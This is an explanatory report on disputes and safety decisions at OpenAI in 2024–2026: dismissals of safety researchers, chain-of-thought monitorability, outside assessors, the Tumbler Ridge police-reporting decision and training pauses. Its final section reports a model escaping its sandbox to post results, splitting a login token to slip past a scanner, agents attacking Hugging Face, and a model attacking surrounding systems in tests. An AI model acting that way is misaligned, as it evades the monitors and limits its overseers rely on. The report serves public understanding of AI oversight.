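### The verdict in Musk's lawsuit

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in 2026, after OpenAI had completed the restructuring. He accused Altman, Greg Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of "stealing a charity". According to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*, he asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the restructuring.

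On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed his claims. The law allowed three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk sued in 2024, and the jury found that any harm to him had happened before the cut-off dates, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

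Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. By the summer, that court had received an appeal from his company xAI in a separate case, in which it accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the verdict confirmed that Musk's lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". The jury found only that Musk had sued too late and did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The judge had already declined to accept the twelve former employees' brief, so no court has tested their claim that OpenAI used the nonprofit's control to recruit and reassure them.

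## Dismissals OpenAI attributed to mishandled information, 2024 and 2026

OpenAI dismissed two researchers in April 2024 and three in October 2026. All five had worked on AI safety, and their dismissals count as removals. The reported reason each time was mishandling sensitive information. Four of the five say OpenAI was really punishing them for raising concerns or working with outsiders.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo and his "leak"

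In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI protected its secrets badly. He feared that foreign spies, especially Chinese ones, would steal the company's algorithms and its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with members of the board. By his account, which thezvi retells in *OpenAI #8*, human resources called his worry about the Chinese Communist Party racist and unconstructive, and gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board.

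OpenAI dismissed him over a different document. He had written down ideas about the safety and security measures that companies would need on the way to AGI, and sent them to three outside researchers for comment. "That's the leak," he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024, in an interview quoted by NDTV. He said OpenAI had found the document by going through his computer, according to Futurism. He denies OpenAI's allegation that it contained sensitive information, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

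Woo and Palazzolo first reported the dismissal in The Information, citing one person with knowledge of it. OpenAI dismissed Pavel Izmailov at the same time, also for allegedly leaking. He had worked on the safety team before moving to reasoning research. The Information did not know what either man had leaked, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Nothing in the reports suggests that Izmailov had objected to anything, so his dismissal is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats objectors.

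Aschenbrenner said that when OpenAI dismissed him, it made explicit that the security memo was "a major reason for my being fired". He had already learned that leaders were very unhappy with him for sharing it with the board. OpenAI says it fired him for leaking information. In an October 2026 statement, the company wrote, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns", which would cover his case.

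The two versions may be compatible. Companies often punish a second offence more severely than a first, so OpenAI may have dismissed Aschenbrenner for the leak and cited the earlier warning over his memo to justify the penalty. The memo would then be a major reason for the dismissal even if the leak was real. But that would hardly excuse OpenAI, because the first "offence" was telling directors about a security problem, which they are supposed to hear about.

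Doubts about Aschenbrenner's loyalty may have been a third motive for his dismissal. He was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, and Transformer noted that he did not appear to have signed the employees' letter supporting Sam Altman in November 2023. Aschenbrenner said that before OpenAI dismissed him, it asked about his actions during the board crisis and about the Superalignment team's "loyalty" to the company.

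Most of this comes from Aschenbrenner's own account. He gave it in detail and under his own name, but he had something to gain from it. Fortune (2025) reports that he published a widely read manifesto on AI two months after his dismissal and turned it into the investment thesis for a hedge fund. A reputation for having warned OpenAI about spies would have helped with both. But he should be able to prove part of his account, since an official warning normally leaves a written record.

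### Why three researchers wanted AI reasoning to stay readable

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the researchers OpenAI dismissed on 1 October 2026, worried about a change in how models reason. Since late 2024, OpenAI has sold models that work through a problem by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought. Because the steps are in words, a person or another program can read them and may catch a model that is planning to cheat. Chain-of-thought monitorability is how well this monitoring works.

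Engineers could instead let a model carry its intermediate results forward as long lists of numbers, sometimes called "neuralese". The model might then reason for longer without writing, but its developers would have much less to read. Written reasoning can mislead, since a model may leave out what drove its answer, but even incomplete notes help investigators. OpenAI's staff used its agents' notes to work out how the agents had attacked Hugging Face.

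All three researchers contributed to a 2025 paper on the subject, which also had authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Korbak and Balesni led it before they joined OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that when the subject became urgent in the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid less readable designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist.

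By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written their own version, which asked AI companies to agree not to pursue designs that would stop people from seeing a model's reasoning. He said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have told the researchers that they were wrong. Pachocki himself called monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", and said he wanted to prevent a race towards models nobody could monitor. A company that gives up a more powerful design alone may fall behind rivals that adopt it, which is why Balesni wanted an agreement between companies. That risk also gives each company a reason to wait for the others.

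### METR, The Information and the search of the phones

Korbak's other dispute was over how much access to give METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. OpenAI had let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, but Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the investigators from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access.

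OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and made Korbak the main technical contact. METR brought in Greenblatt to help analyse the agents' logs, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The investigators initially had two days on site, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Their report still revealed the scale of the attack.

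On 1 September, days after METR published the report, The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the story "confused". Within weeks OpenAI announced an internal investigation into the leak, and its security team questioned several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Balesni said the investigators told him they suspected Greenblatt of the leak.

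The security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones. It found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

Using disappearing messages is poor evidence of a leak, because the deleted messages could also have shown that there was no leak. Korbak called them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had not approved Signal for this use, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

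Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies giving confidential information to The Information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an 8 October letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also denied being the source and said the article had undermined their work on an agreement between companies. That effect is plausible, because a report that OpenAI was getting more powerful models from a less readable design would encourage rivals to copy it. But someone who wanted to stop OpenAI from using such a design might have thought publicity would help.

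### The reasons OpenAI gave each researcher

Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a guard then took his badge and walked him out. The stated reason was how he had communicated with METR. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) printed his post, in which he said that he got no details and nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He told The Wall Street Journal that the company had objected to his use of "unsanctioned channels". He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning about monitorability.

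Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies doing. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he thinks OpenAI dismissed all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

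Wang said OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email, a reason for dismissal unrelated to METR or Greenblatt. The executive had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year earlier. The department did not, so the executive's messages kept appearing in her inbox with nothing to show whose they were. In September she opened a sensitive one by mistake and, she said, told the executive within minutes.

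OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong. She may have opened other messages deliberately or passed something on, but OpenAI has not publicly accused her of either.

In a 9 October statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI also said each had violated policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI has not specified the further breach.

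OpenAI may have been referring to a board-level memo. In their letter, the three people it dismissed mentioned rumours that they had shared such a document, and said nobody at OpenAI had ever asked them about it. If OpenAI did have this in mind, it dismissed them without letting them answer one of the main accusations.

OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private. An employer can have good reasons for that, including the risk of a lawsuit and the privacy of other people affected by an investigation. But privacy does not explain why OpenAI would refuse to give the researchers themselves a written explanation. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them.

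OpenAI can also reasonably argue that it tolerated criticism. The blogger thezvi collected earlier posts in which Balesni put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10% and Korbak said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", though Korbak added that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. Wang helped inspire an open letter calling for slower AI development, and OpenAI did not dismiss all 394 of its employees who signed it. This makes it unlikely that OpenAI punished people merely for expressing alarm. It is weaker evidence about how OpenAI treated people who pressed for outside access or limits on particular designs, because far fewer employees did that.

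### Outside assessors after the dismissals

In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside assessors, to preserve the monitorability of its most advanced models, and to support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety organisations. A research leader told staff on 7 October that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations.

On 12 September, after Anthropic made a similar commitment, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end or restrict its work with METR. OpenAI did not end the work, and on 16 November it announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

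| Assessor | What it will examine | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
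| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment | Six weeks; approved models, documents and researchers only |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access"; OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

These terms fall well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's first assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. thezvi noted that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

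Apollo's terms matter most to an employee who wants to raise a concern. Suppose an engineer knows that a manager switched off a monitor during a test. If OpenAI has not approved the engineer as a contact, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with him, so he cannot speak in confidence. If OpenAI has approved him, Apollo still cannot publish what he says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm a claim and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

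OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved. Some of the terms have improved. METR (2026) disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's evaluation of the GPT-5.6 Sol model before publication. Under the new terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding merely for being unfavourable.

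In October, Anthropic gave METR staff access to its offices, hardware and internal tools, but told employees not to share model architectures because of the risk of leaks. It came closer than OpenAI to giving assessors employee-like access while still protecting the kind of secret at issue in OpenAI's leak inquiry. OpenAI could have protected such secrets without also closing Slack to assessors or choosing whom they interview.

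The dismissals may not have caused the narrower terms. Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI he saw assessors negotiating over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they had to negotiate at all after Altman's promise. If his memory is right, the company was already offering less than Altman had promised before it dismissed him. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the November agreements supported the voluntary White House accord on AI it had signed in September, which requires independent assessments of its safety controls. As thezvi noted, OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge.

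### Monitorability and open discussion

OpenAI has agreed with the second request in principle. In its October statement, it said that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI" and pointed to its published research on the subject. The researchers had asked specifically that companies not make changes that leave models harder to monitor while they still depend on monitoring for safety. OpenAI did not promise that in its statement. Its agreement with Apollo provides a partial check, because Apollo will examine whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to work against its developers.

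The third request is harder to check. OpenAI publicly reaffirmed that it encourages "spirited and highly critical" debate, which is part of what the researchers wanted. The researchers also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The November protocols cover employees' discussions with assessors, but Greenblatt's exchanges with Balesni about a policy proposal were not part of an assessment. An employee who wants to discuss a similar proposal with an outside expert would still need to know which channel to use and who can give permission.

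Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, he has a grievance, and frightened employees are unlikely to confirm it in public. OpenAI could test the claim by comparing how many concerns employees reported before and after 1 October, although a fall could also mean they had fewer problems to report.

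### Twenty House Democrats ask for an explanation

*Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) describes a 29 October letter to Altman led by Representative Greg Casar of Texas. The lawmakers called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what they had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, a question that would require an answer about Aschenbrenner.

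They wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information. That promise would be hard to make without exceptions, because a detailed account of how to bypass a model's safeguards is also safety information.

The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. News coverage in the weeks after the letter does not mention a reply, though OpenAI may have answered privately. A letter from individual members of Congress does not legally oblige a company to respond. In an earlier exchange about cybersecurity incidents, Casar had complained that OpenAI was unwilling to provide information he had requested, according to his office. OpenAI replied to him on 31 August, but the lawmakers said the reply left out the two employees' warnings about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack.

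### Whether SB 53 protects disclosures to METR

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, would probably not protect an employee who gave METR confidential information without permission. All three researchers probably qualified for its protection because their jobs involved assessing severe risks, but METR is not among the recipients the law lists, even when OpenAI has invited it in. Korbak should not have needed protection for what he told METR as part of his assignment, since OpenAI had asked him to do that work.

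The law might still help the three because of what they said inside the company. Korbak says he spent months warning about monitorability, and Balesni took his proposal to a senior executive and a board member. But a general worry that future models will be harder to read might not count as the specific danger the law requires. A warning that OpenAI was about to deploy a particular model without a safeguard promised in its published safety framework would be more likely to qualify.

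SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state (Fortune, 2025). An employee who thought OpenAI had concealed part of such an incident could therefore tell California's Attorney General and claim protection, but if the employee told only METR, OpenAI could treat the disclosure as a leak.

If a court found that a protected warning had contributed to one of the dismissals, OpenAI would have to justify that dismissal on other grounds, and it could hardly do so without explaining the further breach of trust. Aschenbrenner could not have relied on SB 53, which took effect almost two years after OpenAI dismissed him.

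### Retaliation or ordinary enforcement

In both years, researchers who had raised concerns inside OpenAI also communicated with people outside it. OpenAI then dismissed them, citing their handling of information, which is a legitimate ground if the information was secret and the rule was clear. Aschenbrenner admits sending his document and Korbak admits using Signal, but both deny disclosing anything confidential. Wang's case differs because OpenAI accused her of misusing an executive's email.

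The evidence of retaliation is more direct in Aschenbrenner's case. He says OpenAI warned him for going to the board and later named the memo as a reason for his dismissal. If he describes the written warning accurately, OpenAI punished him at least once for raising a security concern, even if the leak later justified his dismissal. None of the three researchers dismissed in 2026 says OpenAI admitted acting because of a safety objection.

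OpenAI also had a clearer reason to investigate in 2026, because someone appeared to have told The Information about one of its most valuable secrets. Balesni and Korbak had been talking privately to the man investigators suspected, and any company might have questioned them. But OpenAI has not publicly shown that any of the three was the source, so its case for the dismissals depends on other conduct that it discovered or already knew about.

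The simultaneous dismissals fit either explanation. One investigation into several people could easily finish on the same day for all of them, and it might uncover unrelated misconduct such as improper use of an email account. Executives who wanted to dismiss three prominent critics might also have used the investigation to find a separate reason for each.

The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees. The security team questioned people besides the three, and some of them may also have used Signal or disappearing messages with outsiders. If OpenAI kept those employees on, that would suggest retaliation against the three, whereas earlier dismissals of less outspoken employees for the same conduct would suggest ordinary enforcement.

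Dated documents could settle much of the rest. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say the company was still writing the rules for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. The policy in force that August, and the message authorising Balesni to speak to Greenblatt, would show who is right. Wang's requests to the IT department and the email system's records would show whether she opened one message by accident or many on purpose. Messages between executives might show whether anyone had discussed dismissing the three before 1 September, when there was no leak yet to investigate.

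The researchers addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, among others. That committee could hire an outside lawyer to read the investigation file, hear the researchers' answers to the unspecified accusation, and publish a conclusion without revealing the secrets involved.

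## Objections to consumer chatbot decisions at OpenAI, Meta and xAI

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT hold sexual conversations with adults, nine months before it dismissed the three researchers. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. In June 2025, some OpenAI employees urged leaders to warn Canadian police about a ChatGPT user who had described gun violence. Leaders decided not to, and eight months later the user killed eight people.

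### Beiermeister and ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults". According to Thubron's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim*, OpenAI had previously opposed copying the sexual mode of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Altman said erotica was only one example of giving adult users more freedom, and that OpenAI did not intend to generate pornography. The company planned to release the feature in the first quarter of 2026, probably for text only. Thubron suspects the decision was partly financial, since OpenAI expected large losses and the adult entertainment industry is worth nearly $200 billion, but Altman did not give that as a reason.

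Beiermeister ran the product policy team, which writes the rules for how people may use OpenAI's products and develops safeguards, so judging this plan was part of her job. She told colleagues that she opposed the feature, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. She also thought OpenAI's protections against child exploitation material were too weak, and that the company could not adequately keep adult content away from teenagers.

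People can reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot should write erotica for adults, but a company can test before launch whether teenagers can get at it. If ten million teenagers used a chatbot and its age check wrongly classed 5% of them as adults (both numbers are invented), half a million teenagers could use the adult mode. Executives who knew of such an error rate and launched anyway would be disregarding the risk. Neither Landymore nor Thubron gives an error rate for OpenAI's check, so it is unclear how strong Beiermeister's evidence was.

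An advisory council on well-being and AI also had doubts and asked OpenAI to reconsider the release, according to the Journal's sources. Landymore connects the dispute to a wider worry that people become unhealthily attached to chatbots, or that chatbots feed their delusions. OpenAI had some experience of these problems from its sycophantic update of April 2025.

OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. It told her it was dismissing her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to the Journal's report, carried by The Currency. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised while working at the company".

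Her dismissal counts as a removal, but the evidence that OpenAI was punishing her for objecting is weak. It is mainly that she was dismissed after she objected and that she denied the accusation against her. According to Thubron, the colleague made the accusation himself, which makes it less likely that executives invented a pretext. They still decided whether the accusation was true and whether it justified dismissal, and they could have judged her more harshly because of her objections.

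Landymore hints at another explanation. Beiermeister had started a mentorship programme for women at OpenAI in early 2025, and Landymore suggests a link with the discrimination claim and with the Trump administration's hostility to diversity programmes. Nobody he quotes says the complaint was about the programme. It would be more useful to know whether the colleague complained before or after Beiermeister began to oppose the adult mode, what the company's investigators found, and what OpenAI did about similar complaints against executives who had not objected to its products.

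The adult mode was still only a plan when OpenAI dismissed her, so it had not yet harmed anyone.

### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

The second dispute began after OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar in June 2025. Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some thought the posts pointed to possible real-world violence and urged leaders to alert Canadian police. Leaders banned the account but did not contact the police.

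On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed a teaching assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 at her former school before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured.

She opened a second ChatGPT account despite the ban. OpenAI says it found this account only after the authorities released her name. Edelson PC (2026), the law firm representing victims and their families, says she used the second account to continue the same conversations.

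OpenAI has confirmed that it considered telling the police and decided against it. Anonymous sources first made the claim that employees had urged leaders to do so. If the sources are right, leaders plainly overrode the employees, because the employees asked for one specific thing that leaders could have done with a phone call. None of the accounts includes a claim that OpenAI punished anyone for asking.

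### Privacy or a warning to the police

OpenAI's rule was to tell the police only about a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. In February 2026 the company said it had found no credible or imminent planning in the suspect's account, as The Independent reported in *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. Under this rule, OpenAI would not tell the police about someone who wrote about shootings for days if nothing suggested that an attack was imminent.

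There is a serious case for a high threshold for reporting users to the police. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit causes a family. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewers find 5,000 accounts as worrying as this one, and five of those users later attack someone. If OpenAI reports them all, the police get five real warnings and 4,995 false alarms, many of them about people who were writing fiction or venting. If one in ten of the users were dangerous, hardly anyone would defend not reporting them. OpenAI's employees seem to have disagreed about roughly this question of how much the posts revealed about what Van Rootselaar would do.

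Local police, however, had visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it, which OpenAI probably did not know. Posts that looked ambiguous to OpenAI might have looked much worse to an officer who knew that history. This is a good argument for reporting before a company is certain, since the police can combine a tip with what they already know. But because the police already had reasons to worry about her, it is also harder to say that a tip would have prevented the shooting.

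*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article on how to regulate such reports, found that OpenAI broke no Canadian law by not reporting her, and would have broken no American law if the events had happened in the United States. An employee who wanted to call the police therefore could not argue that the law required it. An employee who called without permission could not have relied on SB 53, which was not yet in force.

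On this evidence, the June decision looks like a dispute over judgement. Leaders applied an existing rule, perhaps badly, and took a lesser step. The decision would look much worse if they had turned the employees down to protect the company's reputation, as the victims' lawyers now allege.

### Who overruled the investigators

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. Another 30 people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed complaints on 2 September. The new plaintiffs say OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). They say the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane, then overruled the investigators (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead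 of safety*).

The plaintiffs' account goes well beyond what the Journal had reported in February. The newspaper said that some of about a dozen employees wanted to alert the police and that unnamed leaders decided against it, which could happen in any careful organisation. The plaintiffs allege that trained specialists had reached a conclusion and were overruled because of concern about publicity. If that is true, leaders had been told that the threat was credible, which was half of their own test, and decided the rest based on how it would look to the public.

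The evidence for the second version is weak so far. One complaint alleges "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it. Lawyers use that phrase for things they believe but do not know at first hand. British Columbia's lawsuit, filed on 21 September, also alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, says the province bases this on whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, so the claim may add nothing independent to the Journal's reporting.

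Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to the September complaints by calling it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision or that the investigators reported to Lehane. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations factors played no part.

Kwon is in a good position to know, but he also has a stake in the answer. If the investigators already reported to him in June 2025, the decision was probably made in his own part of the company. In the statement Bond quotes, he does not specifically deny that the investigators recommended a referral or say who turned it down. The employees' messages from that June would probably show both, and the plaintiffs can ask for them if their cases go ahead.

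### What OpenAI changed

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa two weeks after the shooting. He said afterwards that they had brought no "substantial new safety protocols", and the justice minister warned that the government would regulate if OpenAI did not change, according to Geist's *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026).

On 26 February, two days after the meeting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Solomon and committed the company to setting up direct contacts with Canadian police, getting better at catching banned users who come back, and periodically reviewing how sensitive its automated detection should be. She also disclosed that OpenAI had already loosened its rule for calling the police "several months ago". Reviewers now consider that a dangerous user may never mention a target, a weapon or a date, and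 mental health and behavioural experts help with hard cases. She wrote that OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June under the current rules.

That comes close to conceding that the employees who wanted to call the police were right, or at least that the rule used against them was too strict. OpenAI moved closer to their position, but nothing shows that they caused the change, which O'Leary credited to the outside experts.

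If OpenAI relaxed its rule months before the shooting, as O'Leary's dates suggest, it could have reviewed the accounts it had recently decided not to report. Van Rootselaar's should have been among the first, since a dozen people had argued about it. O'Leary did not say exactly when each change took effect, so the version of the rule that would have covered Van Rootselaar's account may have come too late. But if it came in the autumn, OpenAI could have called the police before anyone died, using only what it knew at the time. In that case, not calling seems a more serious failure than the original decision, which was at least a hard one.

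On 5 March Solomon asked Altman to have OpenAI re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether the police should see it. Altman told him that reassessments were already under way, Osman (2026) reported. Solomon also said that OpenAI would include Canadian experts in privacy, mental health and policing in its reviews of high-risk Canadian cases, and would report on the new procedures, according to Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols* (2026).

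In April, Altman apologised to the town in a letter quoted in Global News' *OpenAI CEO apologizes to Tumbler Ridge for not alerting police* (2026). He wrote that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not told the police about the account. The first families sued the following week. He clearly admitted that the outcome was wrong, but his apology leaves open whether the leaders who decided in June had been careless, mistaken or unlucky.

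A few days later, OpenAI explained its procedure in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Software flags a conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context. The reviewer can dismiss it, ban the user or pass it on. A smaller number of cases go to a deeper investigation that scores the risk against set criteria. OpenAI still looks for an imminent and credible risk to others, but it has changed mainly what counts as evidence of one.

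OpenAI did not say in that post who makes the final decision on whether to call the police, which is the issue in dispute in the lawsuits. Users can appeal a ban, but the post describes no appeal process for a reviewer whose boss disagrees that the police should be told about someone.

Outsiders disagree about how to fix this. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that companies should have to report violent threats, because at present only people who profit from the product check its safety systems. Geist prefers more transparency to more police reports. A legal duty to report would have given the employees in June 2025 a much stronger case, but it would also push companies to report doubtful cases, and police would visit many more harmless users. Publishing how many cases reviewers escalate, and how often leaders turn them down, would intrude far less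 on users' privacy, but it would not have alerted anyone to Van Rootselaar in time.

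## Training pauses and a cancelled release in 2026

OpenAI's leaders turned down the employees who wanted to warn the Canadian police, and reportedly refused two others who asked for better monitoring of new models. But in 2026 they stopped several training runs, delayed one flagship model and cancelled the release of the next, citing safety each time. These decisions are the best evidence that the leaders of an AI company will sometimes give up something valuable for safety. They are weaker evidence that leaders listen to staff, because most of the decisions followed a test result or an escape by an AI agent, with no known objection from an employee.

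| Date | What OpenAI stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Some weeks before 20 July | Internal use of a long-running model | Limited access resumed before 20 July |
| After the July breach of Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Resumed after two weeks |
| 7 August | Parts of the work on GPT-6 Astra | Release on 3 September |
| By 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Restart on 28 August |
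| 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Restart on 1 October |
| Reported on 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancellation, with more training planned |

### The summer pauses

The first pause concerned a model that OpenAI designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes how the model misbehaved during limited internal use. In one case, OpenAI told it to post its results from a public benchmark only to Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public site for code, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it) and posted them there. Another time, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token to access other systems' private solutions. The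 model split the token in two and reassembled it later so that the scanner would not recognise it.

Earlier models had given up at such barriers, and OpenAI's tests had not caught the new behaviour. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught far more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor.

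In this case, OpenAI's leaders acted on a warning before any serious harm that the company has disclosed. But access had resumed "several weeks" before 20 July, so they probably knew before the Hugging Face breach that a persistent model could get out of a sandbox. Even so, OpenAI later admitted that its monitoring still did not cover every run in which models used tools.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives two reasons for the next pauses. One was the breach, which had an outside victim. The other was early test evidence suggesting that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability, which means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release. In this stage of training, a model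 attempts tasks and developers reward the attempts that score well.

Astra had no part in the breach, so its delay is the better example of leaders responding to a test. Political pressure does not seem to have caused the delay either. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

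OpenAI used the time to isolate its test environments better and to extend its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitors raise a top-priority alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that it is false, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. An employee therefore no longer has to persuade an executive that something is dangerous before stopping it.

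The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. The two employees had asked for something similar before the breach, which would have needed roughly that much, although they may have wanted a version that used less. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in late October that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. Catching a known attack in a replay is easier than catching a new one, but the result suggests that the two employees were right to think monitoring mattered.

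By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack. The company decided to release Astra anyway because it judged the new safeguards sufficient. In tests modelled on the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

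### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

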